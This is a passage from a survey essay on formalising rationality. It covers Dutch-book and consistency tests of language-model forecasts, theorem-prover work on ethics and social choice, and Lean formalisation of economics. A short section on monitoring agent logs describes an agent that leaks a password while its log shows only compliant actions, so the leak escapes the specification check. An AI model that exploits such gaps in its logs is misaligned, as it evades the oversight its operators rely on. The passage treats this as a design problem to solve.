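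Jansson and colleagues propose a stricter condition. If every possible cost of one option is lower than every possible cost of another, its measure must be strictly lower too. This also rules out measuring an option by the width of its range of costs, which would favour a cost between 1.1 and 1.2 over one between 0 and 1. They tested the condition with QuickCheck, a tool that looks for counterexamples among randomly generated inputs, and conjecture that it is necessary and sufficient for never returning an option that is worse whatever happens. Both directions are easy to prove. If the measure meets the condition, such an option has a higher measure than the better option, so it is never a minimum. If the measure fails the condition for some pair of options, a program choosing between just those two will return the worse one, perhaps along with the other.

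They also consider choices with several objectives, such as money and time, which can't be combined into a single total without an exchange rate. Their program instead returns the options that no other option beats on one objective without being worse on another. An option that is best on a single objective isn't always among these, and the counterexamples QuickCheck finds involve ties. For example, if two flights tie for cheapest and one is faster, the program rightly leaves out the slower one.

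Jansson and colleagues observe that two people with the same data can rationally choose contradictory policies if one judges them by the worst case and the other by the expected value. They suspect that public disagreement often comes from such differences rather than from ignoring scientific evidence. Aumann's theorem would not end such a disagreement, because the two people may already agree on every probability.

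## Testing language models against formal norms of coherence

Planning by expected value requires probabilities, which many people now get from language models. Formal norms of coherence can be used to test these probabilities even when there are no known outcomes to compare them with, as with forecasts about 2035. For example, if a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

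### Bets that lose whatever happens

The classic argument for the laws of probability, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, treats a degree of belief as a price. If a ticket pays 1 when A happens and nothing otherwise, a forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.6 considers 0.60 a fair price to buy or sell it at. If she also gives not-A a probability of 0.5, she will pay 1.10 for a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.10. If her probabilities had added up to 0.90, a bettor could have bought both tickets from her, and she would again have lost 0.10. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each of which she considers fair but which together guarantee her a loss.

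A similar argument applies to conjunctions. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.3 and "rain and wind" 0.4. She will buy a ticket on "rain and wind" for 0.40 and sell one on rain for 0.30, which leaves her 0.10 down. If it rains with wind, the two payouts cancel. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays, and if it rains without wind, she pays out another 1. So a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Its probability also has a minimum, P(A) + P(B) − 1, which is the minimum Field gives for an argument with two premises.

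Testing a conditional probability requires a bet that both sides cancel if the condition fails. Suppose the forecaster gives A 0.5, B given A 0.8, and "A and B" 0.3. The first two numbers imply 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the third. A bettor can exploit the difference with three bets at her own prices:

| Her bet | A and B | A but not B | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on B for 0.80, cancelled if A fails | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
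| Buys 0.8 of a ticket on A for 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sells a ticket on "A and B" for 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book exactly when it agrees with some probability distribution. It follows, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, that if there is no Dutch book against a model's answers, no other test of probabilistic coherence can find fault with them. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best Dutch book or shows that there is none.

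### The first consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method of finding questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation, whatever those answers are, and checking whether the model's answers satisfy it. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but passing proves much less because the model may be wrong in ways that nobody tested.

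They began with chess, where programs already play far better than people. Rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. They generated 200,000 positions of this kind and compared the evaluations that Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, gave each position in different orientations. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions.

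They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts on 380 questions, with several variants of each. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, a violation is strong if the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
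| Negation | P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The number of people who have ever climbed Everest never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only a small part of the strong violations. Repeating the same question four times, instead of rewording it, produced less than a fifth as many.

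*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten checks and scored them all by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a simulated market. In this market, the same size of error yields more profit when probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation sum to 1.1, while 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The paper counted a check as failed if the profit reached 0.01.

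They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and o1-mini, which was then one of the best reasoning models. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 24% of the conjunction checks and 41% of the conditional probability checks. On questions generated from news articles, it failed 52%, 23% and 66%.

Paleka and colleagues also knew how these questions had turned out, so they could compare coherence with accuracy. Across models, inconsistency on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with forecasting error, at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the models that were less consistent on negation were, if anything, more accurate on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few models, and that part of the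 correlation arises because better models do better at both coherence and forecasting.

### Guaranteed profits from newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for the best Dutch book against all of a model's answers at once. They tested 15 models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The researchers asked 14 questions, covering four basic ranges and their combinations, each in a separate session so that the model could not adjust its answers to one another.

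In one case, the answers were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sells a third of a ticket on the third gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

These fractions add up to one ticket because a bettor could otherwise make any sure profit as large as she liked by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. With this limit, the largest guaranteed profit is the smallest amount such that all the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than that amount. For the forecaster who gave 0.6 and 0.5, half a ticket on each yields a profit of 0.05, and changing each number by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them coherent.

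Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less between the models, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. Adding the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its answers significantly less coherent, and a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70% reduced coherence even more. When they asked all 14 questions together, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. This doesn't show that the model's separate answers would have been coherent, because, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out, a model that sees all the options together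 can make its numbers fit by simple arithmetic.

Economists have a similar test for preferences, which needs only a record of choices. Suppose a shopper pays €10 for basket X when basket Y would have cost €8, and on another day pays €10 for Y when X would have cost €8. If she always prefers more to less, no utility function fits both choices. One way to score the inconsistency is to count a rejected basket only if it cost no more than a certain fraction of what she spent. The contradiction disappears once that fraction is below 0.8, so she scores 0.8 out of 1. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, which leaves relatively few opportunities for inconsistency. For choices under risk, Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread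 violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and substantially better compliance when models used more reasoning.

### Proof steps that the same model rejects

Writing a proof commits a model to each step, so the model should also accept each step when asked about it separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested this with 300 problems in propositional logic. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". When asked separately whether this follows, it correctly answered no and gave a counterexample. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one error from every logically faulty proof by nine leading models and asked each model about its own errors. The models rejected all of these errors and, on average, rated them trivial or easy to spot.

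To turn this into a score, they defined an epistemic stability index. If r is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects, then

index = 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

The index is 1 if there are no such proofs and 0 if all proofs are of this kind. The logarithm makes the first few contradictions count more than later ones.

| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, out of 300 | Share | Index |
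|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou misread their index as a probability, which it no longer is because of the logarithm. They conclude from GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 that a proof by the model has a nearly 40% chance of contradicting its separate judgements, but the actual share is 19%. The same mistake leads them to conclude that more than half of the models contradict themselves in most of their proofs, when only two do.

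The index also gives a model credit even when it doesn't produce a proof. On some problems, o3 gave up and returned an empty proof, which counts as stable because it contradicts nothing.

### What counts as a model's belief

It isn't obvious what GPT-5.2 believed about A15. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that models have the relevant knowledge, since they show it when asked directly, but fail to use it while writing a long proof. One could also say that a model has no single belief about A15, only different tendencies to produce text in different settings. Bordini and Moreira faced an easier version of this problem with AgentSpeak(L) because they could define belief in terms of the program's stored data, whereas a language model has no list of beliefs to look up.

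Researchers estimate a model's degrees of belief in at least three ways. They ask the model to state a probability, they ask it whether an answer is true and compare the probabilities it assigns to the words "True" and "False", or they sample many answers to the same question and calculate the fraction that agree, so that 12 matching answers out of 16 give 0.75. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared all three methods on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking.

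The stated probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The model was often almost certain of several incompatible answers to the same question, and the sum of its probabilities for a question's answers differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Yet these probabilities did well on some other checks. For example, a model that gives probability 1 to "A and B", to A, and to B given A satisfies the rule for conditional probabilities, but only because 1 × 1 = 1.

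Estimating a model's probabilities by counting its sampled answers guarantees that they add up to 1. This method also assumes that the variation between samples reflects the model's uncertainty about the world, when it might come from the way the software picks words. A violation of a coherence norm can therefore mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method measures them badly.

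With this method, Matta and colleagues report a violation on 31% of two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model was more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the second step alone, with the correct director already named. They consider this incoherent because anyone who answers the full question correctly must also get the second step right. But the rule applies only if the model already accepts the correct first step. A model that is sure the director was someone else, who was born in Paris, can coherently be confident of "Paris" and quite unsure where the real director was born. The 31% figure therefore probably overstates how often the model is incoherent.

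It is also unclear whether a model's answers in different settings express the beliefs of a single agent. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a reason to expect disagreement between settings. Suppose two equally prolific authors wrote the training data, and one always asserts p while the other always denies it. Each has a distinctive style, but 30% of the texts in each style are by the other author. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will assign p a probability of 0.7 when a question is in the first author's style and 0.3 when it is in the second's. A bettor who buys a bet on p from the model at 0.30 and sells it back at 0.70 gains 0.40 whether or not p is true.

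Both numbers are correct as predictions of what the texts contain. They are incoherent only if we read them as one assistant's opinion about p. More training data of the same kind would not remove the difference between them.

Dragonevskiy found some evidence of this in small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the median incoherence within a single question format was almost zero, but comparing a Russian yes-or-no format with an English true-or-false one allowed an average profit of 0.064. The study's registered plan was to drop the project if the medians within formats were below 0.05. They were, and the difference between formats emerged from a later analysis of the same data, which weakens the evidence.

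### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model with consistent preferences for terrible things is also coherent. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

Coherence may still be a useful sign of accuracy as long as nobody optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues found their correlations in models that, as far as anyone knows, were not trained on these checks. Attempts to improve the scores directly have had mixed results. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to formulate the opposite of each question first and then answer both. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and on Bayes' rule from 58.8%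 to 68.6%. The increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over to the other checks.

Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic repair, a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to be consistent with one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy. They point out that a model can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything.

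Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to a bettor's profit. On questions the model had not seen in training, the median incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model became coherent but lost accuracy, falling to chance on simple chains of reasoning. Probing revealed two kinds of failure. In one, every probability was 0.5, and in the other, the probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts.

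Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Eight of the next ten runs avoided the collapse, and average accuracy on new facts was 85%, slightly above the 83% of models trained on facts alone. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, one run in four still collapsed. Training for coherence can therefore work without making a model less accurate, but it seems to need some questions with known answers, and consistency checks were attractive partly because they did not need any.

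### Conditions on an agent's log

A developer can also enforce a norm while an agent is running. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes specifying the behavior of language-model agents with logical conditions on a trace, a log of what the agent did and observed. Some conditions are familiar from ordinary software, such as requiring an agent to verify a customer's identity before retrieving an order. Others concern knowledge and belief. For example, two cooperating agents should commit to a plan only if each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it, which is a small part of what common knowledge would require.

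One of their examples is that an agent should not continue to hold a belief after it has seen evidence against it. With B for belief, we could write this as

`always (seen evidence against p → from then on ¬Bp)`

They mark this condition as speculative, and it is hard to check as it stands, because a log records actions and observations but not beliefs. In their discussion they also give a version that requires only that the agent not *act* on the belief. Suppose the log of a shop's agent contains these lines:

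```
1  get_order(4821)     -> return_status = "received"
2  get_order(4821)     -> return_status = "not_shipped"
3  issue_refund(4821)
```

The agent may issue a refund only if the customer has returned the item. After line 2, the agent no longer has grounds to believe that the item was returned, so line 3 violates the condition. A monitor, a program that reads the log as it grows, could block the refund without anyone having to decide what the agent believes.

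The condition is still too strict as a norm of rationality. In AGM, an agent gives up a belief once it has *learned* that the belief is false, but evidence can be misleading. If the agent has a photograph of the parcel in the warehouse, the second status is probably a mistake, and keeping the belief would be reasonable. A better condition would have to account for the strength of the evidence, which is much harder to state and monitor.

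Barke and Murali also point out that the same run can produce different logs. Suppose the rule is that nobody may lock a file twice without unlocking it in between. An agent locks a file and hands the work to a second agent, which locks it again. The run obeys the rule if the log records the first agent as unlocking the file at the handover, but violates it if the log records this only after the second agent has finished. Barke and Murali therefore want developers to define exactly how a run is turned into a log, and to treat that definition as part of the specification.

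A log can also leave out the most important event. An agent might read an email, leak a password and then send a polite reply. If the log records only reading and sending emails, the agent satisfies the requirement to reply to the emails it reads. One suggested remedy is to forbid every action that the specification doesn't explicitly allow.

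## Arguments for and against formalising norms of rationality

Listing every action that a shop's agent may perform is tedious, and formalising a norm of rationality usually takes even more work. The argument that this work is worthwhile has five premises:

- To formalise a norm, one has to choose between its possible readings.
- If several norms conflict, one can prove that they do.
- If a conclusion doesn't follow from the norms, a program can search for a countermodel.
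- One can list the assumptions behind a result and find out what follows without them.
- A computer can apply the finished norms.

All five are plausible for a single norm about beliefs or means. Whole theories, with many norms at once, are a harder test.

### Filling the gaps in a moral argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must, to avoid contradicting itself, accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Roughly, the argument is:

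1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them.
4. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, rebuilt Gewirth's argument in Isabelle. They could prove the conclusion only after adding premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, the agent ought to pursue it where possible. Another defines interference. They also replaced "ought implies can" with "ought implies ought to can", meaning that whatever ought to be so ought also to be possible.

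Formalising the argument also meant deciding what kind of necessity it involves. The proof uses the kind found in "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Isabelle's model finder then showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one agent and two worlds. Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second.

None of this shows that Gewirth was right, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't claim that it does. Critics who reject the step from "I need this" to "I have a right to this" can now reject the premise that links goodness to "ought". Another premise is that someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is impossible. Taken literally, this means that if an earthquake makes my well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. The formalisation makes this premise explicit, but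 a reader still has to notice that it is too strong.

### Four reasonable norms that conflict

Suppose an option will give an agent one of several prizes, and she has no idea how likely each prize is. We can write {30, 10} for an option that pays either €30 or €10. In 2000 Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu based a theory of such choices on four norms:

| Norm | In words | Example |
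|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A sure prize is better than getting either that prize or a worse one, which is better than the worse one for sure | {10} beats {10, 0}, which beats {0} |
| Independence | If one option beats another, adding the same new prize to both does not reverse their order | If {20} beats {30, 10}, then {20, 0} is at least as good as {30, 10, 0} |
| Uncertainty aversion | A sure middling prize beats getting either a better or a worse one | {20} beats {30, 10} |
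| Top monotonicity | If two options have the same worse prize, the one with the higher better prize wins | {30, 0} beats {20, 0} |

Each norm sounds reasonable, but no transitive ranking satisfies all four:

1. By uncertainty aversion, {20} beats {30, 10}. Adding 0 to both, independence makes {20, 0} at least as good as {30, 10, 0}.
2. By dominance, {10, 0} beats {0}. Adding 30 to both, independence makes {30, 10, 0} at least as good as {30, 0}.
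3. By transitivity, {20, 0} is at least as good as {30, 0}.
4. By top monotonicity, {30, 0} beats {20, 0}, which contradicts step 3.

Bossert and colleagues had published a theorem that only one ranking satisfies these norms, the one that compares the worst prizes first and then the best ones. In 2003 Ricardo Arlegi pointed out that this ranking violates independence. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, revealed a wider conflict by encoding 20 norms from the literature and having a program test combinations of them. According to Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, the program checked about a million cases in a day and found 84 impossibility theorems. Geist and Endriss also proved by hand a general theorem that extends each contradiction to larger numbers of prizes.

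Some of the 84 results were already known, and one unsurprisingly showed that uncertainty aversion conflicts with a norm of seeking uncertainty. The proof above is short enough to find by hand, but it was hard to know which of the many combinations to examine.

### Arrow's theorem with one assumption fewer

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine several voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. One condition on these rules, unanimity, requires the group to prefer a to b whenever every voter does. Another, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of a and b to depend only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, where the group always copies one voter, satisfy both conditions. The theorem also applies to one person who ranks jobs by several criteria, such as pay and location, with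 each criterion treated as a voter.

In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin proved the theorem partly by computer. With two voters and three options, there are 36 combinations of rankings and 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) possible rules. Their program took less than a second to show that only two rules meet both demands, one dictatorship for each voter. A proof by hand extends this result to any finite number of voters and any larger number of options.

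They then dropped unanimity and found that independence alone leaves only 94 rules. Two are dictatorships, two reverse one voter's ranking, and six always give the same ranking. Each of the other 84 produces only two rankings, which differ in the order of one pair of adjacent alternatives. One can check this count by hand. There are six such pairs of rankings. The voters can have four combinations of opinions about the disputed pair of alternatives, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to settle its order. Two of these ignore the voters, which leaves 6 × 14 = 84 rules.

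Tang and Lin studied these 94 rules and arrived at a new theorem. For any number of voters and options, a rule that satisfies independence belongs to one of these types on every set of three options. This theorem implies Arrow's. Unanimity excludes reversed dictatorships and requires every ranking to be attainable, since the voters might all agree on any one of them. Each set of three therefore has a dictator, and sets that share a pair have the same dictator because only one voter can decide that pair.

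Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, were not very impressed by new proofs of old theorems, since some existing proofs explain more. But they knew of no other result like Arrow's that assumes only independence, and Kerber and colleagues quote their opinion that this one "could not have been conjectured without computational aid".

### What to do after breaking a rule

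A theory of norms should also cover agents who have already violated one. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for testing such theories in Isabelle with different logics. One example comes from European data protection law, which requires a company to process personal data lawfully, and to erase the data if it has processed them unlawfully. The paper adds a contract under which the company must keep a customer's data as long as it processes them lawfully. In the example, the company has processed the data of a customer, Peter, unlawfully.

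In standard deontic logic, these premises are inconsistent:

1. The company ought to process the data lawfully, and it ought to be that if it does, it doesn't erase them. By K, it ought not to erase them.
2. It has processed them unlawfully, so it ought to erase them.
3. By D, it can't have both obligations.

Everything follows from a contradiction, and Isabelle duly proved that there is an obligation to kill Mary, another person in the example.

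Benzmüller and colleagues then switched to Lennart Åqvist's system E, a logic with a two-place operator O(q/p), read as "q ought to be, given p". O(q/p) is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. The best worlds could be those where the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, and the next best those where it processes them unlawfully but erases them. Using the model finder, they confirmed that the norms are now consistent and found a countermodel showing that the obligation to kill Mary does not follow.

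System E still requires care. When no condition is specified, it implies that the company ought to keep Peter's data, because the company does so in the best worlds of all. To get the right answer, a program has to derive what the company ought to do *given* that it has processed the data unlawfully. The search for countermodels is also limited, because Isabelle's model finders search only finite models, and Benzmüller and colleagues mention a logic of action that has only infinite ones.

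A formal norm that states what an outcome must be may have to be restated as a procedure before a computer can run it. Kerber and colleagues describe an auction that Caminati and colleagues defined both ways in Isabelle. Caminati and colleagues proved the two definitions equivalent, and Isabelle generated a working program from the procedure. They also proved that the auction never sells goods that aren't on offer, never sets a negative price, and always has exactly one outcome.

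### Can rational judgement be codified?

These examples support all five premises, but many philosophers doubt that rules can capture good judgement at all. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom went beyond any set of rules. John McDowell defended a similar view in 1979, arguing that however carefully one writes the rules, applying them mechanically will be plainly wrong in some cases. Thomas Kuhn similarly argued that scientists value accuracy, simplicity and scope, but that no algorithm combines these values into a choice between theories.

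In 2011 Samir Okasha used Arrow's theorem to support Kuhn's conclusion. If each criterion only ranks the theories, and any combination of rankings is possible, then a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must let a single criterion determine the overall ranking. One way to avoid this is to have criteria also measure how much better one theory is than another, but then someone has to specify how much added simplicity makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

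One can reply that a formal norm need only exclude certain combinations of attitudes, leaving the choice among the others to the agent's judgement. AGM allows an agent to restore consistency by giving up either of two beliefs, and the wide-scope norm allows an agent to abandon an end or change their mind about the means. This reply seems right, but it assumes that the exclusions have no exceptions. The preface paradox suggests that even the requirement of consistency may have exceptions.

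### Idealisation

Another objection is that formal models describe perfect agents and so don't address the rationality of real ones. Harman's objection that logic is no guide to changing one's beliefs is partly of this kind. An agent who imitates a perfect one in a single respect may do worse overall. This makes the idealisation different from ignoring friction in physics, where the predictions become more accurate as friction decreases.

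Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the example of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepts, he will never get round to writing it. In standard deontic logic, he ought to accept and write the review, and it follows that he ought to accept. Most people think he should decline and let someone else do it.

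System E can express both that Procrastinate ought to accept and that, given that he won't write the review, he ought to decline. Logical induction likewise relaxes the idealisation that an agent believes every theorem. Formal models can therefore include many human failings. It is much harder to say which failings a norm should take as given, since Procrastinate could use his laziness as an excuse. Philosophers disagree about this just as much when they discuss it without formal models.

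### Languages, authority and convenience

The choice of a formal language can settle questions that a norm left open. Mally's system failed because it used the material conditional, and Savage's modelling of acts as functions committed him to impossible acts. Benzmüller and colleagues write that the search for the most suitable logic of obligation is still open and will remain so for some time. They propose making logics easy to exchange so that users can compare the results. This helps, but users then need a standard for the comparison. Benzmüller and colleagues rejected standard deontic logic for this purpose because it let them derive an obligation to kill Mary, and they relied on their own moral judgment, not on a logic, to see that there is obviously no such obligation.

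Symbols can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In a 2012 experiment, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research abstracts, and added a meaningless equation to one of them. On average, people from the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation higher, while those from mathematics, science and technology did not. A machine-checked proof may have a similar effect, as the press coverage of Aumann's theorem suggests.

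Defenders can answer that exact statements are easier to refute. Arrow liked to write out proofs "in very strictly logical form", according to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023), and Julian Blau still found mistakes in the original proofs of the impossibility theorem, which led Arrow to adjust its conditions. But Blau could read Arrow's proofs, and the same paper observes that formal proofs are less accessible to outsiders because they are written as source code for particular provers.

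Finally, people tend to formalise whatever is easy to formalise, so a norm's absence from the formal literature is little evidence of how important it is. Coherence has received much more attention than responding to reasons, and there is still no standard symbol for holding one attitude on the basis of another. Tobias Nipkow, who checked Arrow's theorem in Isabelle, called social choice theory "perfectly suitable for mechanical theorem proving", which may be one reason it has attracted so many such proofs. What is easy to formalise does change, and Gewirth's argument would have been out of reach not long before it was formalised.

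### Does formal checking pay?

Nipkow formalised two of John Geanakoplos's short proofs of Arrow's theorem. Each takes about a page in English and at least 300 lines in Isabelle. In one, Nipkow had to add a 20-line argument for a statement that Geanakoplos had not fully justified. In the other, two omissions in the main lemma blocked the formalisation until Geanakoplos repaired them. Freek Wiedijk, using a different proof assistant, found missing cases but no "real errors". In 2009 Nipkow thought it "unclear" whether such work would lead to new insights. Tang and Lin's theorem, published the same year, partly answers this doubt, but it came from searching for results rather than from checking a known proof.

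Kerber and colleagues are enthusiastic about these methods, but they concede that false proofs may not have done economics much harm. They think its greater errors probably come from poor modelling and from mistakes in code or data. Five years earlier, the same three researchers had put more weight on errors in proofs, writing in *The ForMaRE Project* (Lange, Rowat and Kerber, 2013) that establishing new results is error-prone "even for Nobel laureates". One serious error of this kind is in a well-known 2005 paper on matching by John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom. Many of its results fail without an unstated assumption, which Orhan Aygün and Tayfun Sönmez identified by hand in 2013. *The ForMaRE Project* also noted that computer scientists had done almost all the formalisation of economics.

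Garg provides newer and more systematic evidence. By July 2026 ECONCSLIB contained complete formalisations of 20 papers, 14 of them Garg's own. None had a fatal error, but several needed small repairs:

- A theorem says that a certain variance strictly decreases. This is false if a success probability is exactly 0 or 1, because the variance is then zero throughout.
- A bound in another paper seems to be missing a factor of 2. The corrected bound is still enough for the paper's main result.
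- Some theorems were true but had incorrect proofs, and a language model found new ones.
- One proof was too vague at a key step to formalise as written, so the Lean version takes a different route.

This fits the view that false theorems are not the main problem, although 20 papers, most of them by one author, are a small and unusual sample. Formal methods may still help with poor modelling. In a theory of rationality, the norms are the model, so a contradiction between four of them is a modelling error. The difference between Brede and Botta's figures of 13 and 21 also exposed a modelling error, once they had written down the intended criterion as well.

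### Logics and type theories compared

The choice of formal language also matters in practice, because a computer can generally do less of the reasoning automatically in a more expressive language.

| Language | What it expresses easily | What happens automatically | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Finitely many particular statements | A solver can settle every question, given enough time | One must spell out every case |
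| First-order logic | Objects and their properties | A prover finds a proof if there is one, but may otherwise run forever | It can't say that the number of voters is finite |
| Modal logic | Belief, intention, obligation and time | Programs can decide many of the simpler systems | Closure and other idealisations |
| Higher-order logic with simple types | Claims about all properties, rankings or rules | Badly typed expressions fail, and tools look for proofs and small countermodels | No method finds a proof of every truth |
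| Dependent type theory | Constraints that mention values | Plans with unavailable actions fail | The author must supply more of the proofs |

More expressive logics can state Arrow's theorem more generally, but proving it in them has been harder to automate. Tang and Lin's propositional version for two voters and three options has 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, yet a solver shows in under a second that the clauses cannot all be true together. Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss stated the theorem in first-order logic, which needs a separate version for each number of voters, and their prover succeeded only in the smallest cases. Nipkow stated the whole theorem in higher-order logic but had to write the proof himself.

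Types and logics detect different faults. A type checker rejects a badly formed expression as soon as someone writes it, but it would accept the four norms about prizes, whose conflict appears only when a person or program proves it. Conversely, a modal logic rules out a plan to buy bread at home only given an axiom that bread isn't for sale there.

One can also combine the two. LogiKEy treats a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values, so that belief becomes an ordinary definition. In Lean it would be

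`def B (p : World → Prop) : World → Prop := fun w => ∀ v, R w v → p v`

which is Hintikka's definition, with `R` for the arrows. K and necessitation are then theorems. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that the type systems of Lean and Agda are more expressive in practice than the simple types of Isabelle. They prefer Isabelle because it automates more of the proofs and is expressive enough for their purposes.

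### When a language model writes the proof

Automation matters less if a language model can write the proofs the author would otherwise have to supply. Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Kerber and colleagues report that they are typically about four times as long as the informal version, and that a formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres took roughly 20 person-years. Garg, by contrast, wrote no Lean. A model formalises one paper using about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Without the subscription, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost around $16,000.

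The effort required still depends on the subject. Lean is better suited to discrete mathematics than to continuous probability, and two of the papers took more than 100,000 lines each to formalise. The formalisations of another four are incomplete because they rely on theorems that no Lean library contains yet.

Lean checks all these lines, which leaves the specification gap, and Garg found that most errors occur there. Sometimes, for instance, the model would put a claim among a theorem's assumptions instead of proving it. Each paper therefore has one short file with only its definitions and theorems, which goes through several checks:

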